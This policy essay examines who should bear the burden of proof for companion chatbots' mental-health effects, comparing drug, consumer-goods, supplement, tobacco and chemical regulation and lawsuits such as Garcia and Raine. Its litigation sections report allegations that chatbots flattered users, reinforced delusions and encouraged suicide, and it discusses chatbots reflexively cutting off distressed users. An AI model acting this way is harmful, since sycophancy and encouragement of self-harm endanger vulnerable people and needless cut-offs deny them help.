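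Limbic, one of the first four participants in the FDA pilot, has an AI voice agent that delivers 20-minute therapy sessions by phone. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) reports that the service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders or eating disorders. It also describes a trial in which 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model inside Limbic's safety software. Clinicians who did not know which was which rated Limbic's version highest for therapeutic skill. But the trial did not test whether patients recovered, and it excluded people who reported a risk of self-harm.

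Limbic's place in the pilot is not an authorization. The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries as of September 29, 2026, and Moen found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among them (*Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, 2026). British regulators are also still deciding what evidence to require. They opened a testing program for mental health AI on November 23, according to Business Quarter's *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme* (2026).

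### Bernstein's proposal to regulate by impact

The legal scholar Gaia Bernstein (2026) would bring companion chatbots under a similar regime even when their makers claim no medical purpose. *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein's policy brief for the Brookings Institution, argues that regulators should consider how a product affects health, whatever its maker intended. Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot has working safeguards, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. After launch, it would have to report harms and changes in use.

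Because many companion chatbots are already on sale, Bernstein considers recall the most urgent tool. A company could often carry out a recall by changing its software remotely, as carmakers now do. She also argues that proposed bans on companion chatbots for minors are recalls, because they remove an unsafe product until its maker redesigns it. She uses the label partly to soften opposition to banning technology. She notes that more than a third of drug applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and that most companies that reapply eventually win approval.

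Bernstein anticipates that companies might move abroad and that teenagers might evade age checks. She would have Apple and Google remove noncompliant apps from their American stores, and she would require makers to exclude minors by default. Neither measure would work perfectly, but a rule can change what most companies do without stopping every evasion. Her strongest argument is that no company can easily make its chatbot less absorbing alone, because it may lose users to rivals, whereas a common rule would bind them all.

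Bernstein's impact test is harder to apply than she suggests. A regulator can read a maker's advertisements before launch, but can't observe a chatbot's effects until people have used it. If critics must prove an effect on health before the rules cover a chatbot, they still bear the burden of proof at the most important stage. Bernstein thinks the harm can already be demonstrated. The evidence supports her on dangerous responses in individual conversations, but not yet on the average effects of long-term companionship. A legislature could avoid the problem by defining regulated products by features such as simulated affection and long-term memory, as some of the bills she discusses do.

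Congress would probably have to act, though Bernstein says her approach does not require expanding the FDA's authority. The legal definition of a device depends on intent, and she acknowledges that no agency currently has the power to recall companion chatbots.

Calling a ban a recall is also imprecise, because a recall usually follows a finding that a particular product is defective, and the maker can sell it again after fixing the defect. A law that bars minors from every chatbot that simulates companionship requires no such finding. Even a maker that proved its companion safe for 15-year-olds could not sell it to them unless the law gave it a way to submit that proof. If the law did, the ban would work much as Bernstein describes.

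### How well the drug model fits chatbots

A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, but a chatbot's maker may replace the underlying model several times a year. The FDA partly addresses this problem by approving certain kinds of change in advance, along with the tests each must pass. Limbic tested its software with four language models and found that the quality of therapy varied much less than when the models ran on their own. Giese points out that old transcripts are of limited use for testing a new model, because the new model's replies change what the user says next. A major update may need a new study with real people.

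Chatbots also have no fixed dose. The results of the four-week ChatGPT trial may not apply to someone who talks to it for five hours a day, and an approval based on 20-minute sessions would mean little if the software let people continue all night. Makers could set a dose by limiting session length, as Limbic does with its scheduled calls.

The FDA approves drugs for particular uses, and a doctor usually decides whether to prescribe them for others. A ChatGPT user can go from asking about homework to talking about a breakup without a doctor's involvement. Regulators could approve a chatbot for one use and require it to stay within that use, but it would then have to detect emotional conversations and refuse or redirect them. This is practical for a chatbot that only treats insomnia, but in a general-purpose chatbot it would greatly restrict something many adults value.

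Delay is the most serious drawback of requiring proof before sale. Drugs take about nine years to reach the market and medical devices about seven, according to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025). ChatGPT is only four years old. Suppose a chatbot would relieve depression in 10,000 people a year who would otherwise get no treatment. A seven-year wait would deny that relief to 70,000 people, while a one-year trial would deny it to 10,000. Chatbot trials can be much shorter than drug development, so proof before sale need not take seven years. But a maker may still struggle to pay for a trial before it has any revenue.

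A new approval rule would also have to deal with chatbots that millions of people already use. Congress faced a similar problem in 1962, when thousands of drugs on sale had been reviewed only for safety. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess whether they worked, and most stayed on the market in the meantime. By 1984 the agency had found about 1,000 of more than 3,400 products ineffective. Legislators could likewise let chatbots stay available while their makers produce evidence, but they would need to set a much shorter deadline, since few chatbots will still run on the same model two years later.

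## How consumer products, supplements, tobacco and chemicals divide the burden

Most products never go through anything like drug approval. Toasters, vitamin pills, e-cigarettes and industrial solvents each have different rules about who must prove what, and legislators could adapt any of these rules for chatbots.

### Ordinary goods in the United States

An American company can sell most household goods without asking the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) first. The agency can set standards and order recalls, but it usually acts after a product is on sale.

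Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer, distributor or retailer must "immediately inform" the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) if it has information that reasonably suggests a product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. This duty does not require a company to run studies. The CPSC keeps the reports confidential unless it has filed a complaint, reached a settlement or published a safety finding, or the company agrees to disclosure. Doctors and researchers may therefore never learn of a hazard that a company has reported.

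To order a recall, the CPSC must offer the company a hearing and find that the product presents a substantial hazard. It can then require a repair, replacement or refund without showing that the recall's benefits exceed its costs. A ban is harder to justify because, according to the U.S. Code's *Procedure for consumer product safety rules*, the CPSC must find that the ban is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk, that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no feasible safety standard would protect the public adequately. It must also choose the least burdensome rule that would work. If the evidence for any one of these findings is insufficient, the product stays on sale.

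These rules might not cover Fern, the invented companion app, at all. CPSC's 2011 compilation of the *Consumer Product Safety Act* defines a consumer product as an "article", which fits a teddy bear with a built-in chatbot much better than it fits an app. The Act also defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. Severe depression might count as a serious illness, but loneliness or emotional reliance probably would not.

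The system also depends on an agency that can act. The CPSC regained its quorum only on September 8, 2026, according to its *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Consumer Reports complains in *Demand a Stronger Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a petition for tougher regulation, that the agency has become smaller and slower and that important safety rules have stalled. If a regulator is short of staff, a product can stay on sale despite strong evidence against it.

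### The European Union's general safety duty

The EU also doesn't require approval before sale, but it asks more of makers. Since December 2024, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023) has required companies to sell only safe consumer products. Before launch, a maker must analyze the risks and compile a file with the information needed to prove that its product is safe. No authority has to read the file before sale, but authorities can demand it for the next ten years. The maker therefore has a burden of production before launch but judges for itself whether it has met that burden. To have the product withdrawn, an authority must then find that it is dangerous.

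The regulation also requires companies to take account of the precautionary principle. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) explain this as a duty to take precautions when there is reason to doubt a product's safety. They list chatbots among the products covered and treat mental health as part of safety, so a product's design and foreseeable use should not cause, for example, depression, anxiety or poor sleep.

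Under the regulation, a product must be safe in any "reasonably foreseeable" use, even one its maker did not intend. The maker of an email assistant could not ignore emotional use once surveys had shown it was common. The risk assessment must also consider how long people use the product, so Fern's two-week trial would be weak evidence that a year of nightly conversations is safe. A software update that substantially changes the product and affects its safety requires a new risk assessment. After launch, the maker must report any death or serious health effect, including chronic illness, that it learns its product has caused.

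How much of this applies to chatbots is uncertain, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers it questionable to include pure software, given the regulation's legislative history. In *New EU Product Safety Guidelines Released* (2026), another law firm, Clifford Chance, treats AI chatbots as covered. The regulation also excludes services, and a company might argue that an online chatbot is one. Even if the regulation applies, it does not specify how to test a chatbot for effects on mental health or what rate of depression would be acceptable.

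### Supplements and the ephedra ban

American law on dietary supplements puts the burden of proof on the government. Under a 1994 act, the FDA must show a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" before it can ban a supplement as unsafe. Makers do not have to run clinical trials before sale, although ingredients introduced since 1994 face stricter rules. The government bears the same burden for ordinary foods, as SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FD&C* points out.

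Companies sold ephedra, a plant containing stimulants called ephedrine alkaloids, for weight loss and athletic performance. During the 1990s the FDA received reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths among users. In 1997, after several hundred reports of harm, it proposed dose limits and warnings. Critics objected that the evidence was too weak, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004), and in 2000 the FDA withdrew part of the proposal. After more deaths, the agency banned ephedra supplements in February 2004 with its *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated*.

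By then the FDA had about 19,000 reports of harm, according to the Department of Justice's brief in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*, a lawsuit over the ban. Reports alone could not show how often ephedra had caused the harm. Trials could have helped, but makers had no duty to run them, and the FDA thought it would be unethical to sponsor any after so many reports of serious harm. Instead, it turned to Mario Inchiosa, a scientist who used studies of epinephrine, a closely related drug, to estimate that even 9 milligrams of ephedrine alkaloids a day could be dangerous.

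A manufacturer challenged the ban on low doses and won in a district court. The judge held that weighing risks against benefits improperly made companies prove a benefit, and that the FDA could not rely on the lack of a known safe dose. An appeals court reversed the decision in August 2006, about nine years after the FDA's first proposal. It found that the agency had carried the burden of proof throughout and had shown that any dose more likely than not posed an unreasonable risk.

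According to The Tan Sheet's *DSHEA “Unreasonable Risk” Standard Does Not Require Proof Of Harm*, the FDA maintained that it could meet its burden by showing an unreasonable risk, without proving that ephedra had actually injured anyone. A legislature that leaves the burden on critics of chatbots could likewise require them to prove only an unreasonable risk, which is easier than proving that a chatbot caused a particular illness.

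If regulators wait for harm to accumulate, they may lose the chance to run the trial that would settle the question. They could collect thousands of disturbing chatbot transcripts and then find that ethics committees will not approve an experiment on vulnerable people. They would also have no substitute as well understood as epinephrine. This is a reason to require trials early, while researchers are still unsure whether a chatbot helps or harms.

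### The population test for new tobacco products

In 2009 Congress put the burden of proof for new tobacco products on their makers. A company that wants to sell a new e-cigarette must generally apply to the FDA first. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the agency must refuse if there is "a lack of a showing" that sale would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The application therefore fails if the evidence is inconclusive. Medical products generally have to be safe and effective, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* notes, but hardly any tobacco product could meet that requirement.

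When the FDA reviews a tobacco product, the U.S. Code requires it to weigh risks and benefits to the whole population, including people who do not use the product. The agency considers whether the product would make existing tobacco users more or less likely to quit, and non-users more or less likely to start. *How Would an Ethically Responsible FDA* (2020) explains that a harmful product can be authorized if it draws enough people away from a more harmful one.

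Suppose 100,000 smokers who would not otherwise quit switch to a new e-cigarette and gain 5 units of health each, while 200,000 non-smokers take it up and lose 1 unit each. The population gains a net 300,000 units. If a fruit flavor attracts 600,000 non-smokers instead of 200,000, the population loses a net 100,000 units.

A companion chatbot also helps some people and may harm others. Fern might help the lonely widower and harm a student who stops seeing friends. If it raises the wellbeing of 100,000 isolated people by 3 units each and lowers that of 50,000 people like the student by 4 units each, the net gain is 100,000 units. If an advertising campaign at universities doubles the number of people harmed, the net loss is 100,000 units. A regulator could then restrict the advertising and leave Fern available to the widower. The tobacco law similarly lets the FDA limit a product's sale and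 distribution as a condition of permitting it.

A population test also requires a maker to say what its users would otherwise do. The widower's use of Fern may need to be compared with an empty evening, and the student's with dinner with friends. The test would count effects on those friends, even though they have never used Fern. A legislature that adopted it would need a separate limit on severe harm to a minority.

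Comparing chatbots to tobacco is unfair in some respects. Researchers established long ago that smoking kills, while nobody has shown that chatbots harm their users on average. Keeping a new e-cigarette off the market does the public little harm unless it would have replaced something deadlier, but keeping a chatbot off the market could deprive people of company and help with their work. The FDA can also measure the toxic chemicals in an e-cigarette's vapor before anyone buys it, but no laboratory test can show whether Fern will displace a friendship.

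The tobacco law exempts cigarettes that were already on the market on February 15, 2007 from needing this permission, so it can keep out a less harmful new product while deadlier ones stay on sale. A chatbot law that exempted existing products would have the same flaw, and could protect large companies from competitors with safer products.

Even with a clear burden of proof, the FDA has had trouble applying its test of whether a tobacco product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health." *The Tobacco Control Act's PMTA & MRTP Provisions* (Lindblom, 2021) argues that the agency has not enforced the law as Congress intended. *Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health* (Yagi, Lushniak and Miller, 2023) cites an outside review that criticized the agency's lack of transparency and timeliness and urged it to publish objective product standards. A similar test for the public's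 mental health would be at least as vague, so makers of conversational AI would need to know in advance what evidence would satisfy it.

FDA's *Premarket Tobacco Product Applications and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2021) requires applicants to submit investigations of a product's health risks, so that the agency sees everything known about them. This requirement would be easy to copy, and a similar rule for technology companies would have covered Meta's unpublished 2020 experiment.

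### Evidence of risk before tests, or data before sale

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, more than 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market (Bergeson and Engler, 2026, *TSCA Chemical Safety*). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed evidence of potential risk or extensive exposure before it could order a company to test one of them. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, called this a Catch-22, because the tests were the obvious way to get that evidence.

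By 2006 the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of those chemicals, according to *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2006), testimony for the GAO, Congress's audit office. The GAO found that the EPA had restricted only five by 2009. In 1991 a court struck down the EPA's phase-out of most uses of asbestos, a known carcinogen, because the rule lacked "substantial evidence". Congress rewrote the law in 2016, and the EPA can now order some tests without first showing a risk. A regulator who had to show that Fern was dangerous before seeing its conversation logs would be in the same position as the EPA before 2016.

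The European Union took the opposite approach in *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH. Its "No data, no market" rule bars companies from making or selling a chemical that requires registration until they have registered it. Registration generally applies from one tonne a year, and companies must supply more data as the tonnage rises. Companies also had to register chemicals already in use, by staged deadlines, the last of them in 2018.

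A company can register a chemical without the authorities finding it safe. If the company's data are complete but inconclusive, it can usually sell the chemical unless the authorities justify a restriction. The rule therefore makes companies produce the data but leaves much of the burden of persuasion with regulators. It also depends on someone checking what companies submit. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, wants stronger data requirements and complains that the EU's chemicals agency withholds the names of companies that break the registration rules.

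### Which features could carry over to emotional use

The table sets out the five parts of the burden for each regime, with drug approval for comparison.

| Regime | Who must produce evidence | Standard of proof | What must be shown | When | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | Maker | Substantial evidence from well-controlled studies | Benefits outweigh risks | Before sale | Stays off the market |
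| US consumer goods | Agency, though companies must report known hazards | Usually more likely than not for a recall | Substantial hazard for a recall, unreasonable risk for a ban | After sale | Stays on sale |
| EU consumer goods | Maker | No fixed level, but more evidence for complex or risky products | No more than a minimal, acceptable risk | Before sale, then kept up to date | Maker decides first, and authorities may take precautions |
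| US supplements | Government | More likely than not | Significant or unreasonable risk | Mostly after sale | Stays on sale |
| New US tobacco products | Maker | No fixed level, judged by the FDA | Sale is appropriate for the health of the whole population | Before sale, with reports afterwards | Stays off the market |
| Existing US chemicals before 2016 | EPA | Substantial evidence | Unreasonable risk | After sale | Stays on sale, often untested |
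| EU chemicals | Company | A set package of data that grows with tonnage | Hazards and how to control them | Before sale, with deadlines for older chemicals | Usually stays on sale if the data are complete |

The EU's focus on foreseeable use would be especially valuable for general-purpose chatbots, because a regulator could demand evidence about their use for comfort and company without first proving that the maker intended those uses.

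Data requirements could grow with the number of users, as they grow with tonnage under REACH. Fern could launch after a short trial and have to complete a longer one before reaching a million users, by which time its maker might have the revenue to pay for it. ChatGPT is already far above any such threshold, so its maker would get a deadline for completing the longer trial. The law would still have to specify what happens if that trial is inconclusive.

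A duty to report serious harm could also apply to chatbots, but it would need a clear trigger. A toaster company may learn of a kitchen fire from the customer, whereas a chatbot company may have a transcript of a user in crisis without knowing what happened next. Requiring a report on every such transcript would overwhelm the regulator and expose very private conversations. Companies could instead be required to report when they receive a complaint from a user or family, or a notice from a doctor. The regulator could then publish anonymized summaries so that researchers could look for patterns.

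The software recalls Bernstein proposes would be quick, but the repair itself can do harm. If the maker deletes Fern's memory overnight, the widower may feel he has lost a friend. When the CPSC reviews a recall plan, it must consider whether a repair changes what the product is meant to do. A chatbot regulator could similarly require advance notice or a gradual change unless the danger is immediate.

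The law would also have to cover cases in which the regulator fails to act. An overstretched agency leaves dangerous products on sale under the supplement rule and can keep out useful ones under the tobacco rule. If the regulator missed a deadline, the law could allow a chatbot to be sold, as the 1938 drug law did for drugs, but only to adults and with limits on its riskiest features until the regulator decides.

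## What must be proved in court

Someone who believes a chatbot injured them can sue its maker without waiting for a regulator. The chatbot usually stays on sale during the case, and the person suing carries most of the burden of proof. In an American civil court, they must convince a judge or jury that each part of their claim is more likely true than not.

### Defect, causation and damage

Most people who sue chatbot makers rely on negligence, strict product liability or both. To prove negligence, they must show that the maker owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a careful maker can still lose if its product was defective, for example because the design was unsafe or the maker gave no adequate warning. But strict liability applies only to products, and a company may argue that a chatbot is a service or that its replies are speech.

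Under either theory, the injured person must also prove causation and damage. General causation means that chatbots can cause this kind of injury, and specific causation means that this chatbot caused this person's injury. *Science and Causality in Technology Litigation* (Matias and Penney, 2025) examines why courts struggle to connect the two. Iyer (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Litigation and Science*, summarizes their argument that lawsuits concern individuals while statistics describe patterns. Matias and Penney recommend building a chain of evidence, with some experts testifying about the general harm and others about the particular person.

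Statistics alone seldom prove specific causation. Suppose that 160,000 ChatGPT users a year would develop psychosis anyway, and that ChatGPT causes another 16,000 cases. General causation is then true, but each patient has only a 9% chance of being someone ChatGPT harmed. If the patients had no other evidence, all 176,000 would lose in court, including the 16,000 it did harm. ChatGPT would have to more than double the rate of psychosis before statistics alone could satisfy the civil standard.

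Damage is easiest to prove when someone has died, needed treatment or lost earnings. American courts have traditionally been wary of negligence claims for emotional distress alone, so a user who became lonelier or more dependent on a chatbot, but not ill, would have a weak case. Lawsuits will therefore do little about some of the most common harms in dispute.

### Suicide, psychosis and the chat logs

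Suicide and psychosis rarely have a single cause, and illness, bereavement, drugs or trouble at school can all contribute. Under California law, the product need only have been a substantial factor in the injury, as jurors found it was in K.G.M.'s case against Meta and YouTube. An expert still has to explain why the chatbot's part was more than trivial.

Prior illness does not defeat a claim. A defendant is generally liable for making an existing illness worse, even if a healthier person would have come to no harm, but it does not have to pay for the illness the person already had. Separating the new harm from the existing illness can be very hard. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organizations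 representing the family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, the family alleges that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. If this is true, it rules out some other explanations but does not prove that ChatGPT caused his death, because teenagers can hide distress.

Suicide cases are also difficult because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation between someone else's carelessness and the death. They make exceptions, such as when a defendant caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal 24-year-old had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. A chatbot maker could argue that it owes its users no greater duty than the pastors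 owed him. But failing to refer someone is different from encouraging his suicide, and *Nally* did not involve a defective product.

Chat logs provide evidence that most drug cases lack, because nobody can watch a drug act on a patient's mind. In the case of the man who, while using the invented companion app Fern, came to believe that his neighbors were spying on him, the logs might show that he mentioned the idea once in passing and that Fern brought it up every evening for weeks. That would be far better evidence of specific causation than any statistic. The logs might instead show that he arrived with a fully formed delusion and that Fern tried to question it. In either case, the logs would not show whether he had stopped taking medication, what his brother told him on the phone, or what would have happened without Fern.

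### California's risk-benefit test

California moves part of the burden of proof to the maker. *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) involved a man injured while operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground. The California Supreme Court held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court gave makers the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production, reasoning that makers have most of the evidence about feasibility and cost.

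If the man in Fern's case sued in California, and the court accepted that Fern was a product, the test would work as follows:

1. He identifies the design he objects to, such as Fern's long-term memory or its tendency to flatter and agree.
2. He proves that this feature, used in a foreseeable way, was a substantial factor in his illness.
3. Fern's maker must then prove that the feature's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had.

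For the second step, he has to connect his illness to the feature, not just to Fern. An expert could feed his messages to a less agreeable version of Fern and compare the replies. That would be fairly convincing for one message but less so for a whole conversation, since he might have responded differently to the other version's replies.

If he objects to Fern's flattery, the maker will probably struggle with the third step. It could cite Cheng and colleagues' finding that people rate a sycophantic chatbot more highly and are more likely to return to it, but the high ratings may only reflect the flattery, and the return visits may benefit only the maker. A safer design also seems feasible, since companies can train models to agree less. The maker would need evidence that a less agreeable Fern would be worse for its users, perhaps because lonely people would stop using it.

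Memory is easier to defend. Because Fern remembers earlier conversations, the lonely widower does not have to explain every evening that his wife has died. Suppose 200,000 of Fern's million users benefit from its memory, and it contributes to 20 hospital admissions a year. A jury might well accept that trade if the only alternative were a Fern with no memory at all. But suppose Fern could remember the facts of a user's life without carrying suspicions about neighbors from one night to the next. If that version would prevent 15 of the 20 admissions at little cost and keep nearly all of the benefit, the maker would have to justify the original design.

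In many other states, the injured person must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. If the evidence about Fern's memory were evenly balanced, the man would lose in those states but win in California. Even in California, he reaches the third step only if he proves that the feature injured him, and the science is weakest on that question. *Barker* therefore gives chatbot makers a reason to study benefits and safer designs, but much less reason to study whether their products cause illness.

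A plaintiff in California can also win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Courts generally allow this only for designs that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors might know without an expert that people don't expect a chatbot to encourage self-harm, but they would have more trouble saying what people expect of its memory.

### Garcia and the bankruptcy of Character.AI

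Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI had recklessly released a dangerous product to teenagers. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the product liability claims proceed but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Futurism.

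Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* treats it as confirmation that courts are extending product liability to stand-alone AI systems. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it remained undecided whether the chatbot was a product. The narrower reading is safer, because a judge who refuses to dismiss a case decides only that the allegations would support a claim if true. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused a death.

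Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it could not find a suitable buyer. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites both high costs and potential liabilities from litigation, so the lawsuits were not the only cause.

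Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with claims against it may recover only part of what it owes them. A legal system that relies on compensation after an injury protects people poorly if the maker cannot pay. If the platform closes, all its users will lose their companions at once, without any court or regulator having found that the chatbots did more harm than good.

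### Raine and the coordinated cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Proving this would help show that a safer design was feasible.

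OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the complaint in November 2025. It argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT by breaking its terms, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid using the chatbot for self-harm. It also pointed to his years of earlier suicidal thoughts and to the more than 100 times ChatGPT had directed him to seek help.

OpenAI's misuse defense depends on whether the company could have foreseen such conversations. They are hard to call unforeseeable today, given its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning each week. But OpenAI published that estimate after Raine's death, so his parents will need evidence of what OpenAI knew or should have known earlier. The referrals are relevant to causation and to whether the safeguards worked, but a jury would also want to read what ChatGPT told Raine between referrals.

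On February 3, 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated twelve California cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*. OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's father opposed it. The order paused most proceedings and set no trial date. In August a judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law expects its October suits, including the Habib family's, to join the proceeding.

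The petition for coordination covered eight of these cases, all involving GPT-4o. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI fostered psychological dependency through persistent memory, humanlike expressions of empathy, sycophancy, prompts to keep talking and constant availability. They expected to question at least 20 company employees and 15 experts. Coordination lets them share the cost of evidence about what OpenAI knew and whether GPT-4o can cause the alleged injuries. Each plaintiff still has to prove specific causation.

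Other cases involve harm to third parties. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI while the state cases continue. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he said that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

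### Why eight states are suing over claims of safety

Eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had made similar allegations in June.

A state that sues over a deceptive claim can avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation. Under consumer-protection law, it generally has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead people about something important, but not that the product made a particular person ill. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal law against deceptive advertising, has long required companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them, and it usually expects competent scientific evidence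 for claims about health or safety. Many state laws follow the same principles, but they differ on who may demand the evidence and who must prove what.

Suppose Fern's maker advertises that Fern is "proven safe for teenagers", and its only evidence is the two-week trial on 200 adult volunteers. A state could argue that the claim lacks a reasonable basis, even if nobody can show that Fern has harmed a teenager. By making the claim, the company has taken on a burden of proof close to the one a precautionary standard would have imposed. A vaguer slogan, such as "a friend who is always there", would be harder to attack because little in it can be tested.

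The states allege that OpenAI created a façade of safety. Bernard and Hendrix list some of the states' examples, including the company's age ratings and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The complaints also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and assisted with violence, and they treat its sycophancy as manipulation. The states will need evidence of such harms to show that OpenAI's safety claims were misleading, but they do not need a complete scientific account of what caused each harm.

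OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and works with outside experts. It also said that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productivity, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Those figures describe typical use and don't show what happens to the minority who talk to it for hours. Someone who uses it for homework can also use it for comfort.

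This type of lawsuit has a weakness, since a company can reduce its risk by promising less. Makers of wellness apps already have a reason to avoid medical claims, and such lawsuits would give them a reason to avoid safety claims too. Silence is not a complete defense, because hiding a known danger can also deceive customers. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. That accusation is harder to make against a company that never looked for dangers, because it has less to conceal.

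### The European Union's new rules on liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than *Barker* in helping injured people prove causation. It is due to apply, through member states' national laws, to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, so injured people will not have to argue over whether an app is a product. They will not have to prove negligence either.

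The directive allows compensation for "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Depression or psychosis diagnosed by a doctor could qualify, but loneliness or emotional reliance that never became an illness probably would not.

An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but can get help with each side of the evidence:

- Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. For Fern, this might include test results and chat logs.
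- If the maker fails to disclose that evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- Once a defect is established, the court must presume causation if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, causation or both, provided the injured person shows that they are likely.

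The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. In the case of the man who believed his neighbors were spying on him, it might produce medical records showing that his delusion began before he downloaded Fern. National courts will have to decide what counts as excessive difficulty and how strong the evidence must be for a defect to be "likely". If they require almost as much evidence as ordinary proof does, the last presumption will make little difference.

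The directive also lets a maker escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though member states may remove this defense for some products. The defense depends on what science could have revealed, not on what the company knew, so a maker should not be able to rely on its own failure to run an obvious test. Another dispute is likely over chatbots that were on sale before December 9 and have changed substantially since.

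### Whether liability makes chatbots safer

Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that the threat of lawsuits will make chatbots worse for people in distress. A company that fears blame for any conversation later linked to a suicide will tell its chatbot to recite a crisis line number at the first mention of sadness, or to end the conversation. This leaves some people ashamed or frustrated, especially if they already know about the crisis line and wanted something else. Miers and Yeh also expect companies to invest less in detecting suicidal thoughts, because better detection could create new legal risks. They suggest that legislators consider protecting chatbot makers from liability much as Section 230 protects social media platforms.

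Some of their evidence is weak. They cite a study of more than 1,000 Replika users in which 30 people said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide, but the study could not show what would have happened otherwise. Their economic argument is stronger. Suppose emotional conversations with Fern are worth $100 a year to each of 10,000 users, or $1 million in total, and lead to one injury for which a court awards $400,000. By this measure, the conversations do more good than harm. But if the maker earns only $20 a year from each user, it receives $200,000 of the $1 million benefit and pays the full $400,000 award, so it would save money by ending the conversations.

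Supporters of liability reply that without this threat, a company has too little reason to make its product safer. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents the Habib family with Tech Justice Law, wants product liability to make companies put safety at the center of their economic decisions. Spending $50,000 on a better response to delusions could prevent the $400,000 injury, but Fern's maker would have a financial reason to spend it only if it expected to pay for the injury. Under *Barker*, the company could also defend a helpful feature by proving that the benefits to users outweigh the risks. A chatbot that abruptly cuts off a conversation with someone in a crisis might also be defective, so ending the conversation is not always the legally safe choice.

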